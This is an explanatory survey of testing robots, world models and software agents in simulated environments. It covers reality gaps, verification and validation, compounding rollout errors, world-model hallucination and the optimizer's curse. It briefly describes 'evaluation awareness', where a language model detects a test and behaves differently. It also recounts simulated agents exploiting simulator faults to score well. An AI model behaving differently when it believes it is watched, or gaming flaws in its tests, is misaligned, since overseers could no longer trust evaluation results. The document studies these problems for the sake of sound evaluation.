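# Testing AI systems in simulated worlds, and how far the results hold in the real one

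## What a simulated test is and what it can be asked to show

In a simulated test, an AI system acts on a computer program that stands in for the real world. Developers test robot arms, self-driving cars and language models that operate software this way, usually because the same trial in reality would be slow, expensive or dangerous. The result is evidence about reality only to the extent that the program responds to the system's actions as the world would.

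*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) compares how several existing control programs performed on a real robot arm and in SIMPLER, a simulator the team built. The arm had to pick an empty Coke can off a table. In the real trials, the can was placed in three orientations (upright or lying in one of two directions) at 25 positions each, for a total of 75 trials per program.

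Roboticists call the control program a policy. It is a rule or trained model that chooses the next action from what it observes. Here the observation is a picture from the camera on the robot's head, together with a written instruction. An action is a small movement of the gripper, and the policy issues three a second. The state is the whole physical situation, including where the can is, the positions of the joints and how fast everything is moving. The policy never receives the state. After each action, the simulator computes the result in 167 tiny time steps, draws a new picture and passes it to the policy. One complete run of this exchange is a rollout, and its length is the horizon.

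The test is a closed loop because each picture depends on what the policy did before. If the policy were instead shown a film of somebody else's successful grasp, the film would end in success whatever the policy did, so it could never show that a slightly crooked approach knocks the can over.

The usual formal description of a simulated test is a Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and the action. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) lists its parts as states, actions, a transition model, a reward that marks success, a distribution of starting states and a horizon. A simulator then needs only a "reset" operation, which draws a starting state, and a "step" operation, which takes an action and returns the next state and the reward.

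Simulation lets researchers test a policy faster and without risking damage to a real robot. In Li and colleagues' study, the operators stopped testing one policy on the real drawer-opening task after two trials because they thought it might damage the robot. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) reports 128 trials an hour in simulation and 40 on the physical robot. Google DeepMind's robotics team reported in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) that it ran over 90% of its evaluation trials in simulation during development, though it still needed real robots to determine how good the model was.

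### Kinds of simulated world

SIMPLER runs on a physics engine, a program that computes motion and contact from the equations of mechanics. The equations are reliable, but the numbers that go into them are often rougher. Li and colleagues took common object shapes from a public library of 3D models, scanned or reconstructed the less common ones, and resized them to match the real objects. They asked GPT-4 or searched Google for densities, and set friction by the type of material. This was good enough for cans and drawers, which are rigid, but cloth and liquids are much harder to simulate.

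A learned world model is trained on data rather than programmed with equations of motion. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) started from Veo, a video-generation model trained on a large collection of videos and images. The team trained it further on recordings of robots, until it could take a current picture and a planned series of arm positions and generate the frames that should follow, for four cameras at once. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the policy picks an action from a generated picture and the world model generates the next picture from that action. Such a model can simulate objects that nobody has measured or drawn. However, its physics comes only from the training videos, so no rule prevents it from generating impossible events, such as a can melting into a finger.

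A language model can imitate the tools that a software agent uses. The developer gives the model the documentation of, say, a bank's programming interface and has it write the replies the bank would send. The model draws on the documentation and its training text, so the developer can try out a tool without building it. However, the replies can be inconsistent. For example, the imitated bank may confirm a transfer and three steps later report the old balance.

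Developers can avoid that by running a working copy of the software in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can act without touching live systems. The responses then come from the real code. Only the contents, such as the accounts, emails and order history, are invented, though the copy also lacks the live system's traffic and other users.

Everything in a replayed record, such as a driving log or a saved conversation, really happened, but the record contains the world's response only to the actions somebody actually took. If the car under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the van behind it in the log continues at its recorded speed and may pass through the car. To get a closed loop, in which the world responds to the system's actions, developers have to keep the recorded beginning and use another kind of simulator to produce the rest.

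Finally, some tests simulate people. Language models play customers, patients or voters, while simpler rule-driven programs play pedestrians and drivers. A language model plays a customer by drawing on text that people have written and a short description of the role. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found these simulated users excessively cooperative, which raises the scores of the agents that deal with them. Many tests combine several kinds of simulation. For example, an agent may work in a copy of a shop's real software while a language model plays the shopper.

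### Testing a system and testing a plan

The Coke can trials test a system. They measure how often a policy succeeds over many starting situations, and a developer uses that rate to choose between versions or to decide on a release. A simulator can also test a single plan. A robot about to pour from a kettle, or an agent about to move a company's database, can simulate its planned actions from the present state and go ahead only if the result looks acceptable.

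Testing a plan is the harder job, for two reasons. The simulator has to start from the situation at hand, which the robot knows only through its observations. If the simulated kettle stands two centimetres to the left of the real one, the plan can pass and still miss. And a rate forgives some errors, because a simulator that is too harsh on some cases and too lenient on others may come out about right on average. With a single plan there is nothing to average over. (A system that tries many plans and keeps the best-scoring one also tends to pick plans the simulator has overrated.)

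### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers debated when to trust a simulation long before anyone tested a robot policy in one, and their terms apply here too. *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) defines verification as making sure the computer program correctly implements the model its designers had in mind, and validation as showing that the model is accurate enough for its intended use, within the range of conditions it is meant for.

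Li and colleagues found the kind of fault that verification should catch. One of the numerical methods in their physics engine let solid surfaces sink into each other when the gripper closed on an object, so they switched to another method. They could recognize this fault without real trials. Checking whether a simulated can slips as often as a real one is validation, which requires real trials.

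The US Department of Defense (2024), in its Instruction 5000.61, defines accreditation as the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. The instruction requires a record of that purpose, which it defines to cover the class of problem, how people will apply the simulation and the type of output they will take from it. Regulators of automated vehicles also have to decide whether a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

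All three terms depend on Sargent's central principle that a model is valid only for a stated purpose. If people want to use a model to answer several questions, they have to establish its validity for each one. A model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another. Its developers should decide how accurate it needs to be before they start building it, or very soon after. Being too inaccurate under one set of conditions is enough to make a model invalid, but success under many sets does not guarantee success under the rest.

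SIMPLER, for example, was designed so that a policy that does better in simulation also does better in reality, and its makers tested for that. They did not set out to reproduce each robot's behaviour exactly. Someone who wanted to know how often the arm crushes a can would have to validate the simulator again for that question.

In an earlier paper, *Verification, Validation, and Accreditation of Simulation Models* (2000), Sargent distinguishes the builder's risk, which is rejecting a valid model, from the user's risk, which is accepting an invalid one. With only a few real observations to compare against, an inaccurate model has a high chance of being accepted. Sargent holds that it is usually impossible to have high confidence in a model without data on how the real system behaves. This is a particular problem for safety testing, because people least want to collect such data in dangerous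 situations. One of the Gemini Robotics Team's examples is a robot that might put a piece of plastic on a stove. The danger is a reason to simulate that situation, but it also means that few real cases exist to check the simulation against.

### Where simulation and reality can differ

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the reality gap of a policy as its score in simulation minus its score in reality. It traces the gap to observation, action, transition and reward. The paper is mostly a research agenda, but its scheme works for both robots and software agents.

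An observation gap means that the system receives different inputs in simulation and in the real world. A simulated camera may give a clean, complete view, while a real camera's view is delayed, noisy and partly blocked. For language models, Liu and colleagues give the example of the user's language. Standard tests of tool use are mostly in English. In a study they cite, switching the instructions from English to Chinese raised the error rate of GPT-5 from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then filled in a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English.

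A language model may also work out from its inputs that someone is testing it, perhaps because every customer in the database has the surname Test, and may then behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It falls under the observation gap because the clue is in what the model receives. A simulator can contain such a clue even if it gets every consequence of every action right.

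An action gap means that the same command has different effects in simulation and in the real world. A simulated joint moves instantly and exactly as far as commanded, while a real motor lags and overshoots. A software agent may have practised with a few clearly distinct tools and then be used in a real company where four tools seem to do the same thing.

A transition gap means that the same action has different results in the simulation and the real world. For example, a can may slip on a real surface even though it stayed in place in the simulation. Real web services also time out or return incomplete replies, and an agent whose simulated tools always worked has never had to recover from such failures.

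A reward gap is a difference in scoring between the simulation and the real world. A simulated test may score a finished task as a success without accounting for the money and time the agent spent on it. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which changes to the scoring hurt agents' performance more than any other kind of change.

The mix of starting situations fits the scheme poorly. A simulator could respond perfectly to every action and still produce the wrong success rate because its makers sampled too many easy situations. Liu and colleagues cover part of this problem under "observation", but it seems worth keeping separate because fixing it requires a better sample rather than a more accurate simulator.

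The gap also depends on the policy, so no single figure describes a simulator. In one version of SIMPLER, Li and colleagues averaged the results over varied backgrounds, lighting, table textures and clutter. A fully trained policy called RT-1 lifted the can in 90% of simulated trials and 85% of real ones. For RT-1-X, a related policy, the figures were 49% and 76%. The gap is about +0.05 for RT-1 and −0.27 for RT-1-X. A positive gap makes a policy look better than it is, and a negative gap can lead a developer to discard a good policy.

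### Three standards of agreement

How close a simulator has to come depends on what people want from it. To choose between versions of a policy, they need rank agreement: simulation has to put the versions in the order that reality would. To predict how often a policy will fail in use, they need calibration, so that a simulated failure rate of 5% goes with a real rate near 5%. To clear one plan or one particular situation, they need the individual pass to hold. Take three invented policies:

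| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The simulator correctly ranks C last but wrongly ranks B above A. Two measures of this kind of agreement are common in the robotics literature.

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the points come to a straight line when one plots simulated scores against real ones. For each policy, take the distance of its real score from the average real score, multiply it by the same distance for the simulated scores, and add up the products. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances:

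r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Here it is about 0.87, which is high even though the simulator ranked the wrong policy first. Li and colleagues point out two more weaknesses. The correlation is lower when the simulated and real scores follow a curve instead of a straight line, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. And when the policies are about equally good in reality, a little noise in the real trials can change the correlation a lot.

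They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For every pair of policies, check whether simulation and reality agree on which is better. If they agree, the violation is zero. If they disagree, it is the difference between the two real success rates. Then take each policy's largest violation and average these over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

where V(i, j) is the violation for policies i and j. In the example only A and B are in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.2. The largest violations are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Zero is a perfect score. The measure treats a mix-up between near-equals as minor, which is sensible, but it also means that a set of policies within five points of each other can never score worse than 0.05, even if the simulator gets the order exactly backwards. A low MMRV is impressive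 only when the policies really differ.

Neither Pearson correlation nor MMRV measures calibration. A simulator that gave A, B and C half their real success rates (0.40, 0.30 and 0.15) would have a Pearson correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, but it would badly overstate their failure rates. Milder miscalibration is common. Success rates were lower than the real ones in the Veo simulator and slightly higher in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), yet both teams found the comparisons between policies useful. Checking calibration also takes many real trials. With 75 trials and a true success rate of 85%, chance can easily move the measured rate by eight points either way, so the five-point gap for RT-1 may be due to chance.

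A simulator can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in individual conditions, because its errors cancel out. In the same RT-1 results, the simulated and real averages were close, but the simulated success rate was 96% against a real 72% with the can in one position, and 76% against a real 88% in another.

A false clearance is a plan that passes in simulation but fails in reality. If 100 plans pass in simulation and 12 of them fail when someone carries them out, the false clearance rate is 12%. Suppose the simulator also rejected 20 other plans, 12 of which would have worked. The success rate is then 100 out of 120 both in simulation and in reality, which is perfect calibration, but the simulator rejected only 8 of the 20 plans that fail in reality.

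The false clearance rate can also mislead, because a very strict simulator can have a low rate while passing hardly anything. Some false clearances are bad luck, since a real robot can fail on the second try at something it managed on the first. Repeating the real trial several times is the only way to tell bad luck from a fault in the simulator.

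## Why simulated runs break down as they get longer

A simulator uses the state it produced at one step as the starting point for the next, so a small mistake early in a rollout affects everything after it. A simulator that is very accurate over one step can therefore be useless over a thousand. Theory gives some idea of how fast the errors can build up, and experiments on learned simulators show what they look like.

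### The simulation lemma

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which gives an upper limit on how far a policy's total reward in the simulator can be from its total in reality. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for agents that learn a model of an unknown environment and plan with it.

Suppose that every step earns a reward between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the can is still in the robot's gripper and 0 if it is not. With H steps, the highest possible total is H. The simulator scores each state correctly, but its probabilities for the next state are slightly off. Total variation distance measures by how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to the same event. If the can really has a 3% chance of slipping at this step and the simulator gives it 2.9%, the difference for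 that event is 0.001. Assume that the distance is at most ε for every state and action. The lemma then follows in five steps:

1. Start the policy in reality and in the simulator from the same state. While the two runs are in the same state, let the policy take the same action in both.
2. Pair the random outcomes of the two runs so that they agree as often as possible. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) restates the classical fact that, with the best pairing, the next states differ with a probability equal to the total variation distance. Here that is at most ε.
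3. The chance that the runs have separated is therefore at most ε after one step, 2ε after two steps and tε after t steps.
4. Runs that are still together earn the same reward, and runs that have separated earn rewards that differ by at most 1. After t steps, the expected rewards therefore differ by at most tε.
5. The first reward comes before any error, and the last comes after H − 1 steps. Adding up 0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε gives εH(H − 1)/2.

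If ε = 0.001, the bound over 30 steps (ten seconds for an arm that takes three actions a second) is 0.435 out of a possible 30, or about 1.5%. Over 1,000 steps, or five and a half minutes, it is 499.5 out of 1,000, or about 50%. The simulator is equally good at each step in both cases, so the difference comes only from the length of the run.

Step 3 overcounts a little, because two runs that have already separated cannot separate again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) corrects for this. At each step, at least a share 1 − ε of the runs still together stay together, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of all runs are together after t steps. Adding up the differences gives a bound of H − (1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε. The correction changes almost nothing for 30 steps, but it lowers the bound from 50% to 36.8% for 1,000 steps, and from 100%, which is no use to a developer, to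 57% for 2,000 steps.

No better bound is possible under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. In a version of their example with the can, the real gripper never drops the can and earns 1 at every step. The simulated gripper drops the can with probability ε at each step, and after a drop it cannot pick it up again and earns 0 from then on.

### When the errors stay smaller

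The dropped can is a worst case because every error lowers the score and none is undone. If the simulated arm instead has a 10% chance at each step of picking the can up again, it spends only about 1% of its time without the can, and the simulated total after 1,000 steps is about 1% too low instead of 36.8%. A policy that recovers from its own mistakes also recovers from many of the errors the simulator introduces.

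Errors can also cancel, as they partly did across the can positions in the RT-1 trials. And they only matter in situations the policy encounters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions the policy meets in the simulator, instead of the largest error anywhere. A simulated kitchen that models boiling water badly can still be good enough to test a policy that only moves cups.

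Developers can keep errors from building up by resetting the simulator to fresh measurements of the real system or by running short rollouts. The episodes in Google DeepMind's Veo study, for example, lasted eight seconds.

### Errors that grow by themselves

Total variation is a poor measure of error for many physical simulators. If a simulator with no randomness puts the can a tenth of a millimetre from where it really ends up, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the two states are not identical. The lemma then puts no limit on the error. For such simulators, it makes more sense to measure how far apart the two states are and how the next step changes that distance.

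Let L be the most by which one step can multiply the distance between two states, known as the Lipschitz constant. Let ε now be the largest new error that the simulator adds at each step, measured as a distance. The error after a step is then at most L times the error before it, plus ε. After H steps, the total is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εH if L is 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a bound of this type for learned models and calls the underlying problem the "compounding error phenomenon". With a new error of 0.1 mm per step, the bound looks like this:

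| L | After 30 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| 1 | 3 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 14 m |

A bound of fourteen metres after 100 steps is too large to give any information about where a can on a table is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that long rollouts can magnify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics are contractive, meaning that L is below 1. A can settling into a padded tray is contractive, since it ends up in much the same place from slightly different starts. Small errors grow when a bottle is balanced on its edge, because a tiny difference decides which way it falls.

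In some systems, small differences keep growing almost everywhere. Such systems are chaotic, and the weather is the usual example. If two runs of a chaotic system start a small distance δ₀ apart, their distance after time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. A forecast is useful until the distance reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens at time ln(Δ/δ₀)/λ. Halving the initial error adds ln 2/λ to that time, and it adds the same amount however small the error already was. For example, if errors double every two days, halving the initial error buys two more days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would buy about 20. (The formula stops working once the two runs are as different as any two randomly chosen states, since they can hardly move further apart after that.)

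Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, finds the same logarithmic limit for learned world models when the dynamics stretch small departures from a symmetry. The departures add up in proportion to time if the dynamics neither stretch nor shrink them, and level off if the dynamics shrink them. A learned model can also get the rate of growth wrong. On a chaotic test system with 40 variables, an ordinary neural network overestimated the largest growth exponent by a factor of about 3.4, which would make the system seem predictable over a much shorter time than it is. A network designed to respect the system's symmetry recovered all 40 exponents almost exactly.

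Chaos undermines tests of a single plan more than it undermines estimates of success rates. A simulator can't predict how one particular die will land after a long tumble, but it may still get right how often each face comes up. Climate researchers rely on this. According to *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* (2026), a useful climate emulator (a fast learned substitute for a climate simulator) has to reproduce the long-run statistics and predict how the system responds to outside disturbances, but it doesn't have to forecast the weather on a given day.

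How long a simulated run stays stable depends heavily on the type of system. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) holds that learned simulators will eventually diverge on any sufficiently hard problem, but that quite long stable runs are possible if the system repeats itself or keeps the same statistics over time. If the system settles into a steady state, a run can stay stable indefinitely, because the state it has to predict stops changing. Systems that neither repeat nor settle are the hardest, and for those what matters in practice is how long the simulator needs to be accurate.

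### Simulators that receive their own mistakes

The bounds above assume that the error per step stays below ε everywhere. This is doubtful for a learned simulator, because developers measure its one-step error on recordings that resemble the training data. Once a rollout drifts away from those recordings, the next error may be much larger than ε, which takes the rollout even further away. *CasEm* (2026), a paper on learned simulators of physical systems, notes that a low one-step error does not guarantee a reliable long rollout.

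*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in Ctrl-World, a video model of a robot arm. The model takes six recent frames and the arm's planned positions, and generates the next five frames for three cameras. During training, the six recent frames always come from a real recording, but in a rollout they soon come from the model itself. If the edge of a bowl is slightly blurred in the first clip, the next clip is worse, because the model has never had to continue from a blurred bowl. That worse clip then becomes the input for the one after it. Within seconds the bowl turns into a shapeless blob, and the arm drifts away from its commanded path.

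More training on real recordings does not stop long runs from breaking down, because the recordings never contain the model's own mistakes. Researchers use the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between the training data and the model's inputs during a run.

A policy under test can also take a rollout outside the training data even if the simulator makes no errors. If all the recordings show competent robots, a clumsy policy will do things that nobody recorded, such as pushing a cup with the back of the gripper. The simulator will still generate a next frame, and that frame will probably look reasonable.

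### Hallucination in world models

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call such output hallucination, meaning predictions that look fluent and plausible but have diverged from the real dynamics. They hypothesize that hallucination is mainly a data coverage problem and occurs where the training data are thin.

To test this, they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recorded runs (427 hours of video) from 210 control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. Each recording includes the true actions and rewards, and each task has a working simulator, so the team could check what would really have happened. The dataset deliberately mixes runs from expert policies, experts with noise added to their actions, random actions and people playing with a keyboard. The data is spread very unevenly across tasks, with the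 20 largest making up 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%.

The team trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten. The model has an encoder that compresses each picture into a code, a dynamics model that predicts the next code from the action, and a decoder that turns codes back into pictures. Hansen and Wang identify three types of hallucination:

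- In perceptual hallucination, the picture is wrong before anything has moved. Given a maze that was not in the training data, the model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze. Every later step then takes place in the wrong maze.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the model largely ignores the action. The video looks fine, but it would look much the same whatever the policy did. The team checks for this by shuffling the actions between recordings. If the predictions hardly get worse, the model was not using them.
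- In scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during the rollout. In the video game Pong, for example, the ball jumps back into play after a point.

For a simulated test, a world model that ignores actions may be the worst of these failures. The test still looks like a closed loop, but the tested system's actions no longer affect what happens next.

The team also developed three warning signals that need no knowledge of the true outcome. The first turns the predicted code into a picture and back, and measures how much the code changes. The second measures how much the prediction moves during the last stages of its calculation. The third repeats the prediction with different random numbers and measures how much the results differ. The team divided all three by the amount of motion in the scene, because more motion would raise the signals by itself. On about 9,000 held-out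 sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with how badly the rollout went.

That figure is good evidence that the signals work, but it does not measure the link between hallucination and thin data. The evidence for that link is more indirect. On four tasks, the team mapped where the recordings were dense and where the first warning signal was high, and the signal was highest at the sparse edges. The amount of data per task was a poor guide. It picked out the sequences with hallucinations only slightly better than chance. It seems to matter more whether the data include situations like the present one than how much data there is. (The signals also had a strong rival in one case. The amount of motion alone identified diverging scenes about as well as they did, though it was worse at identifying ignored actions.)

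The stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. When the team continued training but sampled each task equally often, rather than each frame, all three warning signals fell and rollouts became more accurate on average. The improvement was modest, just under one decibel on a standard measure of picture accuracy.

For the ten held-back tasks, the model needed new data. Before any were added, its rollouts were far less accurate than a forecast that simply repeated the last frame. The team collected 50 runs per task in several ways and trained the model further on each set. In the method they propose, the model imagines several possible courses of action, and the system then carries out the one with the highest warning signal, so the new data come from where the model is weakest. They then used each version of the model to plan actions, and scored the results in the tasks themselves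 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Data added | Planning score on the ten new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| 50 runs in which the controls did nothing | 0.163 |
| 50 runs of random actions | 0.228 |
| 50 runs guided by the warning signal | 0.325 |
| 50 expert runs, or 50 runs of human play | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 0.390 |

Taking random actions without any model scored 0.118, so the guided runs closed a bit more than half of the gap to expert or human data, without needing an expert or a human player. Training on runs in which the controls did nothing made the model's pictures much more accurate, enough that its rollouts beat the repeated frame, but it made planning worse. From such data, a model can learn to draw a new scene very well without learning what the actions do in it.

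The planning scores come from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. More importantly, the 50 "real" runs came from the tasks' own simulators, so the study shows how well a learned simulator can match another simulator. Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings apply to models with billions of parameters, or to physical robots, whose sensors are noisy and see only part of the scene. Their model has only 350 million parameters, and a larger one trained on far more video might have fewer gaps or just different ones.

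### Training a model on its own rollouts

Exposure bias remains with better coverage, because even a perfect set of recordings contains only real histories. Bardhan and colleagues therefore trained Ctrl-World further on histories it had generated.

Their procedure starts from one real observation in a recording. The model generates between zero and nine clips in a row from the recorded arm movements, with each clip feeding into the next, so its history contains anything from almost no errors to severe ones. It then generates 16 alternative continuations. The team compares each one with the real video using three measures of picture similarity, and adjusts the model toward the best continuations and away from the worst. This is a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward is similarity to the real video.

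The team tested the new version on held-out recordings, in rollouts of 14 clips, or about 11 seconds. On the external cameras, a standard measure of visible difference from the real video fell by 14%. The new version was better on about 98% of the recordings, and eight specialists who compared pairs of videos preferred it 174 times out of 217. Quality still declined as the rollouts got longer, but more slowly.

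Much of this gain may come simply from letting the model practise on flawed histories. The team also tried a simpler method without ranking alternatives. The model received its own history and had to reproduce the true frames, and the results were only slightly worse.

The improved model produced better pictures but still made the tasks look easier than they were, so it was not a calibrated test. The team ran three robot policies on three tasks, with five real and 11 simulated trials for each combination. The correlation between simulated and real progress rose from 0.796 to 0.822, and the mean maximum rank violation fell from 0.053 to 0.006, but with so few trials these differences are hard to interpret. The overestimate is not surprising, since the reward concerned only how the video looked, and nothing in the training penalized a grasp that looked right but would have slipped. The team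 suggests adding rewards for correct physics and geometry.

### Two years of simulated weather

Robot rollouts usually last seconds. Weather models show what can happen over thousands of steps, and decades of detailed records are available for checking them. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, started nine learned weather models on January 1, 2021 and ran them for two years, or 2,920 steps of six hours. These models compete with conventional forecasts over periods of up to 15 days. The team recorded when the values began to grow exponentially, which they call blow-up, and when the large-scale pattern of the seasons was lost. For air temperature near the ground, the results were:

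| Model | Days until blow-up | Days until the seasons were lost |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none in 730 | none in 730 |
| SFNO | none in 730 | none in 730 |
| DLESyM | none in 730 | none in 730 |
| Pangu | none in 730 | 181 |
| FuXi | 431 | 185 |
| GraphCast | 360 | 228 |
| GenCast | 76 | 96 |
| AIFS | 41 | 599 |
| FourCastNet | 8 | 60 |

Accuracy over a few days was not a good guide to accuracy in long runs. In further experiments with small versions of Aurora, the team found only a moderate correlation between a version's error after one step and how accurately it simulated the seasons over four years. The version with the coarsest map and the longest steps (24 hours) simulated the seasons most accurately.

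Stable and unstable models differ largely in how they respond to small disturbances. When the team added random noise to the starting weather, Aurora and SFNO removed it over the following steps and then produced realistic weather, while in GraphCast the error grew exponentially. This fits the theory above, since the stable models behaved like systems with L below 1, at least for this kind of noise.

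Other researchers have built learned simulators to be stable from the start. *Hierarchical Implicit Neural Emulators* (2025) presents a model of turbulent flow that predicts several future states at once, using a rough forecast of the later states to guide its prediction of the next one. The model kept the flow's characteristic jets for 100,000 steps, while models that predicted one step at a time soon drifted and broke down. *Thermalizer* (2025) also tests rollouts of up to 100,000 steps, using a second model to remove errors as they build up. These results show that long rollouts are possible, at least for fluids whose statistics stay the same.

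### Visible collapse and plausible errors

FourCastNet's temperatures left the plausible range within days, and the bowl in Ctrl-World's video turned into a blob. A person or a simple range check can spot failures like these, so a developer can discard the run and lose only some computing time. A rollout that goes wrong but still looks right is much worse, because its result still counts toward the score.

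Pangu's rollout never blew up, but it settled into a state that no longer changed with the time of year. Each map could look acceptable on its own, and only a comparison over months revealed the fault. Checks on averages can also miss a fault. In AIFS's rollout, temperatures in some places blew up after 41 days, while the large-scale seasonal pattern stayed within the normal range until day 599.

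Errors in robot world models can also start small. *MEND* (2026), a method for finding and correcting hallucinations, counts a rollout as free of hallucination if the true dynamics allow every predicted state at its step. It found that hallucinations are local and become more concentrated as they grow, so a score for the whole frame can miss a fault in one patch. The definition doesn't cover how often each outcome should occur. A simulated can that never slips breaks no law of physics on any single run, but a developer who counts the slips over 1,000 runs will underestimate how often real cans slip.

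Aurora is the most stable of the nine weather models, but even its realistic rollouts are no evidence that the simulated weather follows from the starting weather. Lehmann and colleagues gave it the weather of January 1 but set the date to June 1, and within days the simulated temperatures moved to those of June. When they replaced the starting weather with a picture of a cat, Aurora still went on to produce realistic weather.

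The model may also react too little to small changes. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites earlier work in which tiny changes to Aurora's starting conditions spread more slowly than they would in the real atmosphere. It also tested four recent AI weather models. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors. The damping that keeps a model like Aurora stable is probably partly responsible. Forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starts and use the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. If small differences grow too slowly, the spread is too narrow and the forecast looks more certain than it is.

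An AI policy under test constantly disturbs the simulated world. A weather model can run by itself for years and stay close to the patterns in its training data, but a robot policy pushes, grasps and drops things at every step, and the test depends on how the simulator responds. *Stable probabilistic emulation of partially observed dynamical systems* proves that its emulator remains stable over long runs, but says that stability and correct long-run statistics are not enough for physically meaningful behaviour. Disturbances take a learned model outside its training data, where it is most likely to fail, and researchers rarely analyse how it responds to them.

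## Plans chosen inside a simulator and the faults they exploit

A robot or software agent can use a simulator to choose between plans as well as to check a single one. It generates several candidates, simulates each from the present state, scores the predicted effects and carries out the best-scoring plan. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, calls this imagination-based planning. If an arm has to move a can past a wine glass, a plan might gain 1 point if the can ends up on the shelf and lose 10 if anything touches the glass.

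When the agent checks only one plan, as with the kettle, it uses the simulator to decide whether to reject that plan. If the predicted result is unacceptable, the agent tries another plan, asks a person or does nothing.

A simulator's errors do more harm when it is used to choose between plans than when it is used to test a fixed policy. Testing a fixed policy doesn't select for errors, but a planner picks the plan with the highest simulated score, and a plan can score high because the simulator overrates it.

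### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose an agent compares 100 plans that are all equally good, with a true value of 0. The simulator scores each plan with an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the agent picks the highest. The chance that all 100 scores are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single score is below x. For x = 2 that is only about 10%. The highest score is about 2.5 on average, so the winning plan looks 2.5 better than it is. The gap grows with the number of plans:

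| Equally good plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

The lower rows are realistic. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that existing planners often run the world model thousands of times for a single decision.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Choosing the plan with the highest simulated score still helps, because plans differ in real quality. If the true values and the simulator's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 plans scores about 3.5 above the average plan, but the real gain is about 1.8, half of what the simulator predicted. Larger errors raise the winner's score and shrink the real gain. With errors three times as large, the winner scores about 7.9 above average and the real gain is only 0.8.

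Scoring the winning plan again with fresh, independent errors would give an unbiased estimate. Running the same simulator twice usually repeats the same errors. If the friction is set too high, it is too high in both runs, so the new score has to come from a different simulator or from the real world.

A simulator used to veto bad plans similarly becomes less reliable when an agent can keep proposing new ones. If the simulator wrongly passes 5% of bad plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 bad plans is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

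### Searches that find the simulator's faults

In the example with 100 plans, the winner was just lucky. Real planners also improve their candidates. The cross-entropy method, for example, samples many action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples new sequences close to those, and repeats. If the simulator lets the can pass through the glass when the wrist moves in some odd way, the search will move towards that movement because it scores highly.

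Researchers have long known that simulated agents can exploit a simulator's faults. In 2018, Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of anecdotes from digital evolution, in which programs breed simulated creatures for some ability. Some creatures had evolved to exploit errors in the physics calculations, for example to swim impossibly fast. The same year, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game where monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from shooting, but these movements did not work in the actual game.

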